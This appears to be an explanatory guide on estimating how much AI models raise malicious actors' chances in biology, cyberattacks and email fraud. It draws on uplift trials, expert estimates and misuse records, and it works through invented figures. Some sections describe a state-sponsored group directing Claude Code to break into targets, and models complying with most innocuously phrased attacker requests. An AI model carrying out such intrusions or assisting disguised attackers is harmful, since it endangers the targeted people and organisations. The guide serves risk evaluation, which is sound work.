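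Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The researchers gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

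Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

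Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

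The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The estimate makes a large average effect unlikely for these novices and models, but it is also consistent with no effect.

In the same statistical model, the improvement in completing the three central tasks was only 1.32 times, and the interval again included no effect. An evaluator should therefore not multiply a gain of 1.42 on each of three tasks to get a gain of almost 3 for the whole sequence.

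The participants' behaviour suggests why AI didn't help more. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

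### A trial on digital tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourfold improvement in accuracy, which seems to contradict the laboratory trial. The study, by Scale AI, SecureBio and their university partners, gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Ten had no background in science or engineering and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

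The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they grow faster than the success rate. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Multiplying an actor's success rate by 4.16 would therefore overstate even this study's result.

On four of the tests, the researchers also had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of these, including a virology test where the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better.

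The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. The novices sometimes rejected good answers or failed to elicit the models' best answers. An evaluator who entered the model's score as the actor's AI-assisted capability would therefore overstate what these novices achieved. But a novice who copied the model's answers would have done better, so the gap could close quickly as people learn when to trust a model.

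### How both results can be right

The physical steps in laboratory work, which a written test leaves out, can't explain the difference on their own. If AI tripled the share of people who knew what to do, and those people were as likely as before to do it correctly, the share who finished would also triple.

A better explanation is that the laboratory participants could find much of what they needed without AI. They had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of videos. Suppose 80% of the internet group eventually learned what to do, and AI would have raised this to 95% (both figures are invented). AI would then raise the final success rate by only about a fifth, however difficult the physical work. Even specialists often got the written test questions wrong, so novices without AI mostly failed, and AI had much more room to help.

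One result from the written tests supports this explanation. In a virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the most important research paper. The group with AI scored 53% and the group without AI scored 58%, which was not a clear difference. They suspect that the paper removed most of AI's advantage, but they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help.

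The studies also differ in what a novice had to do with an answer. A novice taking a test only has to copy a correct answer, but one working in a laboratory has to put it into practice, and a wrong answer can waste days. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff include a senior author of the laboratory trial, points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the trial could use o3, but most still couldn't finish the work.

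The digital study is the better guide for an actor who needs to answer difficult questions on paper, but evaluators should start from the trial by Hong and colleagues for an actor who needs to work in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study, and an average of 1.4 and 4.16 wouldn't describe either actor. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their estimate doesn't cover an actor who still has to do both.

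### Trials with newer models

Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may help more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes two uplift trials. Participants wrote a virology protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) in one trial and planned a catastrophic biological scenario in the other.

According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the card, protocols by people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The average with the even older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, lower than with Opus 4.6, so part of these differences may be due to chance. In the planning trial, the assessors judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

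These participants only wrote plans, so the trials can't show whether people using the newer models could carry them out. No laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model seems to have appeared yet. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

Trials of any kind are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. OpenAI had earlier run a GPT-4 trial with 100 participants, so the survey may have counted only recent models. Anthropic's trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups that small can reveal only very large effects, so most "with AI" entries will have to rely on other evidence.

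### Structured estimates of cyber risk

Nobody can run a trial in which a state's best hackers spy on real targets, so Murray and colleagues combined incident data with expert judgement. With the help of four cybersecurity experts, they chose nine scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and method. They favoured common and realistic attacks, and left out any where they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

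For the baseline, they used data from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. An expert reviewed each of the nine models. An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary step, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the steps:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)

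The researchers then asked how each probability, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage would change if attackers had AI of a certain ability. They defined that ability by performance on Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They considered the best AI from about October 2025 and a hypothetical AI that could complete every task they used.

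They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because a single scenario could require 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total annual harm.

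The table shows the estimated effect of the best AI of late 2025, using RAND's five levels of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to top state operations (OC5).

| Attacker | Attack | Total expected harm | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Email fraud | Higher; the largest increase of the nine | Higher |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher | No improvement |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher | Higher |
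| OC3 | Overloading a service so that it fails | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware, small company | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware, large company | Lower | Higher |
| OC4 | Disrupting small infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC4 | Disrupting large infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower | No improvement |

The two decreases in total harm may come partly from the method. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could get in the way of capable attackers, which is plausible. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off some of the high values and lowered the average.

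The largest increase, for email fraud, is also uncertain because email fraud depends on persuading people, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion. The simulated experts had to use a model's hacking ability to guess how well it would deceive someone. They may be right that AI helps with personalised emails, but the test scores provide little support for the size of the increase.

Human and simulated experts also disagreed on the one scenario they both assessed. Their probabilities were close, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, the simulated experts' figures for them are too low.

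Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against using the exact numbers for decisions. That warning is worth heeding because multiplying the factors compounds their errors. If experts overestimate each of the four main factors by 20%, the total is about twice as high as it should be (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The laboratory trial is a rare case where this kind of judgement can be checked against a result. Biology experts and experienced forecasters who had not seen the results predicted that 12% of novices would complete the central tasks with the internet and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The experts and forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed. They also appear to have overestimated how much AI would help, though too few novices succeeded to be sure.

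The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's predictions. This suggests that even one trial can settle some disagreements, though the new estimates could still be wrong. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, evidently because they expected other obstacles to limit the effect.

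The cyber study's breakdown of an attack into steps is its most useful part for an actor table. An evaluator can take the steps for a ransomware gang, replace the estimates with newer evidence where it exists, and label the remaining estimates as judgement. The "best AI" setting already needs replacing, because Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. The hypothetical AI that completes every task may now be a closer match for current AI.

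### Records of misuse

Records of misuse show what people try to do with AI, including people who would never volunteer for a trial. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned for it in that period, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to classify it.

Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. More than two thirds used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The difference is hard to interpret because the score partly reflects how harmful the requested activity is.

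The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at recognising dangerous activity, the share could rise without any change in what attackers did.

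Even a real increase would not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without Claude. A skilled hacker who saves an hour and a beginner who does something new could both get high scores.

More surprisingly, Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. The correlation was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was an equally poor guide, and it made little difference whether people used a chat window, a programming interface or a coding agent.

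This result fits the idea that skill matters less when AI does more of the work, but the way accounts entered the data could also explain some of it. If Anthropic notices people either because they are clearly skilled or because their requests are clearly dangerous, the data would be missing unskilled people with harmless-looking requests, and skill and danger would seem less related than they are. Skill is also hard to judge from a conversation in which the model writes most of the code.

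The data also come from one company, which designed the score, assigned it and banned the accounts. They don't include people who used other companies' models or ran open-weight models on their own machines. An evaluator can use the records to show that a certain kind of misuse happens, but not to estimate how common it is or how often it succeeds.

#### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind a spying campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. Sophos describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored and says it had about thirty targets, including government bodies and critical infrastructure. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to existing security-testing tools. People set the overall direction, while the agent searched for weaknesses, broke into systems and decided what to try next.

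The group broke into targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and some low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to how it linked the techniques so that the agent could carry out most of an operation without help. An evaluator who looked only at the number or type of techniques would have missed this.

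The GTG-1002 case shows that an agent can do much of the work in a real intrusion, but it is weak evidence that a beginner could achieve the same. The group built its own system around the agent, which takes skill, and a state-sponsored group could probably have attacked some of these targets without AI. AI may have mainly helped it work faster and attack more targets. A beginner could gain much more if someone shared a finished system, so the access entry should record whether the actor can get one.

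### Do novices gain most?

Whether AI helps novices most depends partly on how the gain is measured. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4% and a trained graduate's from 20% to 35% (invented figures), the novice gains more as a ratio, but the graduate gains five times as many percentage points. Many people expect novices to gain most because they have the most to learn, and this expectation helps explain why AI developers' biology thresholds focus on people with little expertise.

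The best evidence for the belief comes from the digital biology tests, where novices with AI beat experts without it on three out of four. But the study didn't measure how much experts would have gained from AI. To test the belief, researchers need to give novices and experts the same tasks, with and without AI.

OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 did this for writing plans. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the accuracy of the biologists' answers improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Neither improvement was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old, so this is only a hint that experts may gain more. In the laboratory trial, people with more biology experience did not clearly gain more or less from AI. But Hong and colleagues could check this only for growing cells, and all their participants were close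 to novices.

The cyber evidence doesn't clearly show which actors gain most from AI either. In the estimates by Murray and colleagues, amateurs had the largest increase and elite state hackers had a decrease, but the scenarios in between followed no consistent order. Amateurs and elite state hackers were each represented by only one scenario, so choosing different attacks could easily have changed the pattern.

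Murray and colleagues' method also leaves out the beginners who might gain most. They excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't carry them out. If AI made such attacks possible, the ratio would be meaningless because its baseline would be zero. They acknowledge that this case needs a different kind of model. Sophos argues that AI lowers the minimum skill an attacker needs, and so brings in people who had the intent but not the means. This could increase the number of attackers even if each newcomer remained much less capable than an expert.

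Based on reasoning rather than measurement, Chan and colleagues expect the pattern to vary with the kind of help. They think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Specialists may mostly gain speed. States may gain proportionally less because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more when a state combines it with trained staff and advanced laboratories.

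In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons, but considered this conclusion much less clear than for earlier models.

Evaluators should therefore not assume that novices gain the most from AI. That assumption is most plausible when the actor lacks knowledge that a model can supply, or when an agent can do nearly all the work. It is least plausible when the actor has to judge the model's advice or carry it out by hand, because people with some training can do both better. Evaluators who can run only one trial might learn more from people with some training than from complete beginners, who may fail with or without AI.

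### Writing the entry

For the small-time fraudster, suppose that 9 of 30 beginners succeed at the mock fraud when they have the new model. The finished entry might read as follows, with all figures invented:

- **New open-weight model used as a chat assistant, October 2026:** 15–49%, best estimate 30%. Trial with 30 beginners, one weekend each, ordinary spam filters in place.
- **Kind of help:** works alongside him on messages and replies; no help with collecting the money.
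- **Same model used as an agent:** 20–60%, best estimate 40%. Judgement of five fraud specialists; no trial yet.
- **Records of misuse:** people already use models to write such messages; success rate unknown.
- **Review:** February 2027, or sooner if someone releases a ready-made fraud agent.

The agent has its own line because the trial tested only people using a chat assistant. If the actor could use either the agent or the assistant, readers given a single figure of 30% would miss the possibility that he soon stops writing the messages himself.

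## Comparing the two columns to decide what to test

Evaluators have to compare the two capability columns step by step to see where the model helps. If a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, it may have supplied one missing skill or made the attacker slightly better at every step, and a test designed for one of these cases could easily miss the other. Both columns must use the same comparator, time and budget, or the difference between them will include more than the model's effect.

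### Marking each step

Evaluators first split the pathway into steps small enough that one answer fits the whole step. "Find out about the target", for example, is usually too broad. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, separates outside research on an organisation from research inside its network, and a model might help with only one.

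For each step, evaluators record whether the actor could complete it without the model and whether they could with it. If the actor could complete it either way, evaluators also record how long the step takes, what it costs and how many times a month the actor could do it. They can then sort the steps into four groups.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not, now can | Fails | Succeeds | A skill test |
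| Could, now faster or at larger scale | Succeeds | Succeeds in less time, for less money or more times a month | A volume and cost test |
| No change | Succeeds | Succeeds about as often, at the same speed and cost | No test |
| Still cannot | Fails | Fails | A watch on the next model |

In a skill test, people who resemble the actor attempt the step with and without the model, and evaluators count how many complete it. In a volume and cost test, people who can already do the step repeat it as many times as they can in a fixed period. Evaluators should count only results that meet the standard these people reach without AI. Otherwise, a model that helped someone write a thousand useless emails would appear to offer a large gain.

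Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between "capability uplift" and "throughput uplift". It suggests measuring how long a task takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs, and how easily AI can repeat it against many targets.

For each "still cannot" step, evaluators need a cheap task they can repeat on each new model. They should record how far participants got as well as whether they finished. In Anthropic's virology trial, nobody produced a complete protocol with either model, but people using the newer one made fewer critical errors. Evaluators should also date the entry, because a failure shows only that those participants failed with that model. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February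 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Evaluators should decide what counts as "can" before they sort anything. It could mean one success within the actor's time and budget for a single attack, or succeeding often enough to be worth the effort for a fraud run as a business. Even then, a rise in success rate from 5% to 10% may not fit any group well. Evaluators should treat it as a change in skill, because a test that only counts attempts would miss it.

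It also helps to record how good the evidence for each mark is. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) grades AI's effect on each step of an attack: no demonstrated effect, shown in research papers, shown in real attacks, or in large-scale use. These grades show which marks rest on little evidence, but not what a particular actor gains, because a technique that works in a research paper may be far beyond a beginner. Guo and colleagues found that most reports of real attacks describe only the outcome, so the step at which AI helped is often unknown.

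The same procedure works outside cybersecurity. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its graders score each element of a participant's plan separately, including how likely the plan is to succeed. The framework also distinguishes between using the model to write a plan from scratch and using it to improve an existing plan. Evaluators would choose the first task for an actor who could not plan the attack alone, and the second for one who could.

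### Gains in expertise and gains in scale

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) is a matrix that sets out what five levels of human attacker might gain from AI. In slightly simplified wording:

| Actor | Gain in expertise | Gain in scale | Gain from tools that others build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Causes harm once they have access | Learns that cyberattacks are an option | Can use the best existing techniques |
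| Technical person who isn't an expert | Carries out a whole attack | Learns that cyberattacks are an option | An automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a cybercrime group | Attacks well-protected targets | Personalised phishing and other crime in bulk | An automated attack tool |
| Cybersecurity expert | Runs a long-term, advanced intrusion | Finds and ranks targets | An automated attack tool |
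| State | Invents new kinds of attack | Greatly expands its existing operations | An automated attack tool |

The expertise column mostly covers steps an actor could not do before but can do with AI, and the scale column mostly covers steps the actor could already do but can now do faster or at larger scale. An evaluator can use the matrix to check that they have considered both kinds of gain for each actor. For a cybercrime group, it is easy to think of larger phishing campaigns and forget that AI might also help the group break into a bank it could not break into before. The two gains need different tests, even though the actor is the same.

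For people with little skill, the entry under scale is learning that cyberattacks are an option. This presumably counts as scale because it could increase the number of attackers, which a trial can't measure.

The last column covers actors who may never use the model themselves. For example, a beginner might buy an attack tool that an expert built with AI. Evaluators would then need one test of whether experts can build such a tool with the model and another of whether beginners can operate it.

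The matrix has no baseline and no numbers, so its cells are ideas for what to test, not findings. It also has a row for AI models that act on their own, which an actor table leaves out.

### Email fraud in numbers

This example compares the beginner and the organised crew from the first table in this guide. The beginner now pays someone to collect the money, which works a quarter of the time. All figures are invented.

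| | Beginner without AI | Beginner with AI | Crew without AI | Crew with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a month | 400 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Recipients who reply | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Those who reply and then agree to pay | 5% | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Agreed payments that the actor collects | 25% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| **Successful frauds a month** | **0.1** | **3** | **64** | **880** |

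The bottom row comes from multiplying the four rows above it. For the beginner without AI:

400 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.1

Without AI, he succeeds about once in ten months. Only 0.4 victims a month agree to pay, so evaluators could reasonably say that he can't get victims to agree. With AI, 12 victims a month agree. Getting their agreement therefore belongs in "could not, now can" and calls for a skill test with beginners. Sending emails belongs in "could, now faster or at larger scale", and collecting the money belongs in "no change".

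The crew could already carry out every step of the operation. Its successes would rise from 64 to 88 if AI improved only its reply and agreement rates, and to 640 if AI increased only the number of emails it sent. Evaluators with money for only one test of the crew should therefore measure how many more emails AI lets it send.

A test of the crew's persuasiveness would also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in replies from 8% to 10%, at the usual level of statistical significance, evaluators would need about 3,200 emails in each group. To detect the rise in agreement from 20% to 22%, they would need about 6,500 exchanges in each group. They would need only about 370 emails and 430 exchanges to detect the beginner's larger improvements. In practice they would need more, because emails by the same participant tend to resemble each other.

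The volume test should cover handling replies as well as writing emails. According to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), generating one personalised email costs between $0.002 and $0.004, so 50,000 would cost the crew $100 to $200. But the crew would have to handle 5,000 replies a month instead of 400, and cheap emails won't help much if its staff can't keep up. The more useful measurement is how many exchanges one person can supervise with the model without losing more victims than before.

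#### Ratio against difference

AI multiplies the beginner's successful frauds by 30 and the crew's by about 14. But the crew causes far more additional harm, because AI adds 816 frauds a month for the crew and 2.9 for the beginner.

The choice of measure matters when a threshold refers only to "material uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this wording in one developer's cyber policy. Only the beginner's gain would count if "material" meant at least 20 times as many frauds, while only the crew's would count if it meant at least 100 more frauds a month.

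The ratio helps evaluators find people whose abilities have changed, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to zero. If the beginner's true baseline were 0.05 frauds a month instead of 0.1, the ratio would double to 60, while the difference would barely change. The difference is the better guide to harm if evaluators also estimate how many such actors exist. If each fraud does equal damage, about 280 beginners would add as much harm as one crew, so in a country with 1,000 such beginners and two crews, the beginners would add more harm.

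The beginner's motivation matters too, because he gives up after a few failures. With an average of 0.1 successes a month, he has about a 90% chance of earning nothing in his first month. With an average of 3, the chance is about 5%. AI could therefore lead many people to continue when they would otherwise have quit, and comparing two monthly rates leaves this out.

#### The independence assumption

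Multiplying the rates this way assumes that the steps are independent, so that a victim who replies only because the email is better is as likely to agree to pay as one who would have replied anyway. It also assumes that the rates stay the same when the actor sends more emails.

Neither is certain. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write suspicious emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A more convincing email would attract sceptics who waste the scammer's time. Suppose the beginner's original 2% of recipients agree to pay 10% of the time, but the 4% who reply only because of AI agree 4% of the time. He would then complete 1.8 frauds a month instead of 3.

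Volume can have a similar effect. If the crew's larger mailings triggered spam filters and halved its reply rate to 5%, its successes would fall from 880 to 440. Evaluators can check for such effects by following the same mock victims from the first email to the payment. If they recruit new victims for each step, they could get the total wrong even though they measure each rate correctly.

### When the bottleneck moves

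The crew's 880 frauds also depend on collecting 880 payments. Suppose it can collect only 150 a month because it has few accounts through which to move the money. Without AI, this limit doesn't matter, since the crew collects only 64. With AI, the bottleneck moves from finding victims to collecting their money, and the crew completes at most 150 frauds a month instead of 880.

The crew then gains 86 frauds a month instead of 816, which multiplies its monthly total by 2.3 instead of 14. At its improved success rates, it reaches the limit with about 8,500 emails, and the other 41,500 add nothing. A volume test that counted only emails would therefore greatly overstate the danger. It would also now take only about 30 beginners to add as much harm as the crew.

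Bank fraud offers a precedent for this limit. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) studied how criminals emptied stolen bank accounts in the United States. Criminals needed "mules" to receive the stolen money and forward it in a way that banks couldn't reverse. Florêncio and Herley argue that the difficulty of recruiting mules limited the amount of fraud. Their evidence is that login details sold for only about 5% of what the accounts contained, which nobody would have accepted if the accounts had been easy to empty.

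They conclude that slightly reducing the number of stolen accounts would not reduce fraud, because criminals already had more than they could empty. By the same reasoning, an AI model that helped criminals steal more accounts would not have increased fraud. The evidence is indirect and old, and newer ways of moving money may have loosened that limit, but it is a good reason to ask fraud investigators what the limit is now.

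Evaluators should check the bottleneck even when they expect the model to change nothing there. Here the bottleneck is collecting payments, which would normally need no test because nobody expects the model to help with it. But if the model helped the crew raise its limit from 150 to 300, the number of frauds would double. Evaluators should also check what the next bottleneck would be if AI removed the current one.

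#### Measuring bottlenecks by cost

Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks by estimating the resources each phase of an attack takes. They chose thirteen major cyberattacks since 2010 and asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat them. The experts assumed that the attacker was a Google security specialist of average skill with no AI tools. Any phase that took at least 10% of the total resources counted as a bottleneck.

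Preparing the attack software was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%. These figures are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack.

Even so, each phase's share of the total cost limits how much AI can save there. If AI made preparing the software free and changed nothing else, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Researching the target would then account for 30% of the remaining cost, so a test of the next model should give that phase more weight.

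Cost shares suit actors who can already complete every phase. They can miss a phase that costs an expert almost nothing but that a beginner can't do. Evaluators should use cost shares for "could, now faster or at larger scale" steps, and for the rest, look at whether people like the actor succeed or fail.

A lower cost can also create attacks that nobody would have attempted before. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal's earnings:

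value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack

Suppose a program has 1,000 users, each worth $20 to an attacker, and an attack costs $50,000 to develop (invented figures). The attacker would lose $30,000, so the program's small user base protects it. If AI reduces the development cost to $5,000, the attacker makes $15,000. He already had the skill to carry out the attack, so a skill test would show no change, but now he has a reason to do it. A cost test should therefore check whether new targets become profitable, as well as how much cheaper it becomes to attack existing ones.

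Evaluators should also measure the cost per useful result. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million Enron emails for passwords. A conventional tool did it for $1.50 and found just over 300. Language models cost $60 to $100, but one found over 600, with fewer false alarms. The researchers calculated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. An evaluator who compared only the cost of each search would have concluded that criminals had no reason to use AI.

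### High scores and moderate risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, at Cisco, showed how a model can score well on a misuse test without making much difference to attackers. They wrote 100 requests an attacker might make to a chat assistant, such as asking for help with a faulty script. Each request covered a single technical task and mentioned no harmful purpose. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

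The models complied with about 90% or more of the requests. Claude and GPT-4 answered just over half correctly, and Gemini answered a third correctly. When the researchers stated the malicious purpose openly, compliance fell to between 64% and 81%. Refusals therefore offered little protection against an attacker who asked careful questions.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate after also considering whether attackers would adopt the method and what harm would follow. They judged that it saved some time and made learning easier, but didn't greatly reduce costs or let one person attack many more targets. Complete beginners still couldn't carry out a whole attack, and experts gained no new kind of attack. Without these considerations, someone could easily have reported the results as a serious danger. In terms of the four groups, the assistant mostly made steps slightly faster for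 people who could already do them.

They also give a real example of a misplaced test. Researchers had shown that language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation recorded a sudden fall in phishing after a free web domain provider shut down. The timing suggests that criminals depended more on free domains than on good writing, though other explanations are possible.

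The judgement of moderate risk rests on a small study. It included no requests about getting into a network or moving between machines inside one, and it graded some answers by looking for expected phrases. The models it tested date from 2023 and 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would be more concerned if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate, or if someone released tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack.

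#### Whether the judgement still holds

The best 2026 evidence mostly supports it for ordinary criminals who ask a chatbot for help. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions on cybercrime forums and chat channels, using a collection of more than 100 million posts. They found that AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program. Beginners got more use from ready-made scripts, and experienced members often mocked beginners' attempts to write malicious software with AI.

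AI had made more difference to work that criminals already did in bulk, such as running fake social media accounts and writing romance scam messages. Hughes and colleagues also identify cashing out and other routine administration as a major barrier to growth, which fits the example of the crew that can't collect enough payments.

Forum posts are imperfect evidence, because people who profit from AI may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues argue that successful users would want to boast or sell their methods, which is plausible for small-time criminals but less so for a disciplined gang. Their study excludes organised crime groups and states. The posts they quote also end in 2025, before the strongest current models were released.

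The judgement doesn't apply to AI agents. GTG-1002, a capable spying group, had an agent carry out most of its operation, work that a chat assistant could only have advised on. An open-weight model has since turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Both cases come close to the developments that Lukošiūtė and Swanda said would worry them.

An actor table should therefore mark the two uses separately. "Moderate" is still a reasonable estimate for a low-skilled criminal with a chat assistant. For a skilled group with an agent, evaluators should treat the 2025 judgement as out of date and run a new volume and cost test. For a beginner with an agent, there is too little evidence to keep the old mark or replace it, so a skill test is especially valuable.

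### Does the table presuppose the result?

Evaluators fill in the "with AI" column before the test and then use it to decide what to test. A critic could object that this assumes what the test is supposed to discover. If evaluators expect no change at a step, they don't test it, so they never find out whether they were wrong.

Results from Rodriguez and colleagues show that this danger is real. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 hacking challenges. It succeeded on about 40% of the tasks that involved evading detection, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting software flaws. They noted that earlier evaluations had concentrated on exploitation and often overlooked evasion. Anyone who chose tests based on the usual expectations would have focused on exploitation and missed the model's strongest area.

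A related objection to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so perhaps evaluators should test everything and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that any framework will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities.

That reply justifies having priorities, but evaluators' forecasts can still be wrong. Suppose a table has ten "no change" steps, and each mark has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one mark is wrong. Evaluators who never look at those steps will probably miss the error.

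They can reduce this danger by running an automated test of the model alone on every step, including those where nobody expects a change. This test can't show what the actor would achieve, but an unexpectedly high score is a reason to reconsider the mark. Evaluators can then reserve trials with people, which cost much more, for the steps where a change seems likely or a mistake would matter most. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), quantitative risk models can help evaluators find where a new benchmark would reduce uncertainty the most.

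Evaluators should also write down what result would prove each mark wrong. For the beginner's exchanges with victims, the table lists a predicted rise in agreement from 5% to 10%. If agreement in the trial is 5% in both groups, the step moves to "still cannot". If it rises to 20%, the model helps more than predicted, and the estimate of 3 frauds a month doubles to 6. Recording the prediction first, as in the pre-analysis plans that Zhang recommends, prevents anyone from later claiming to have expected either result.

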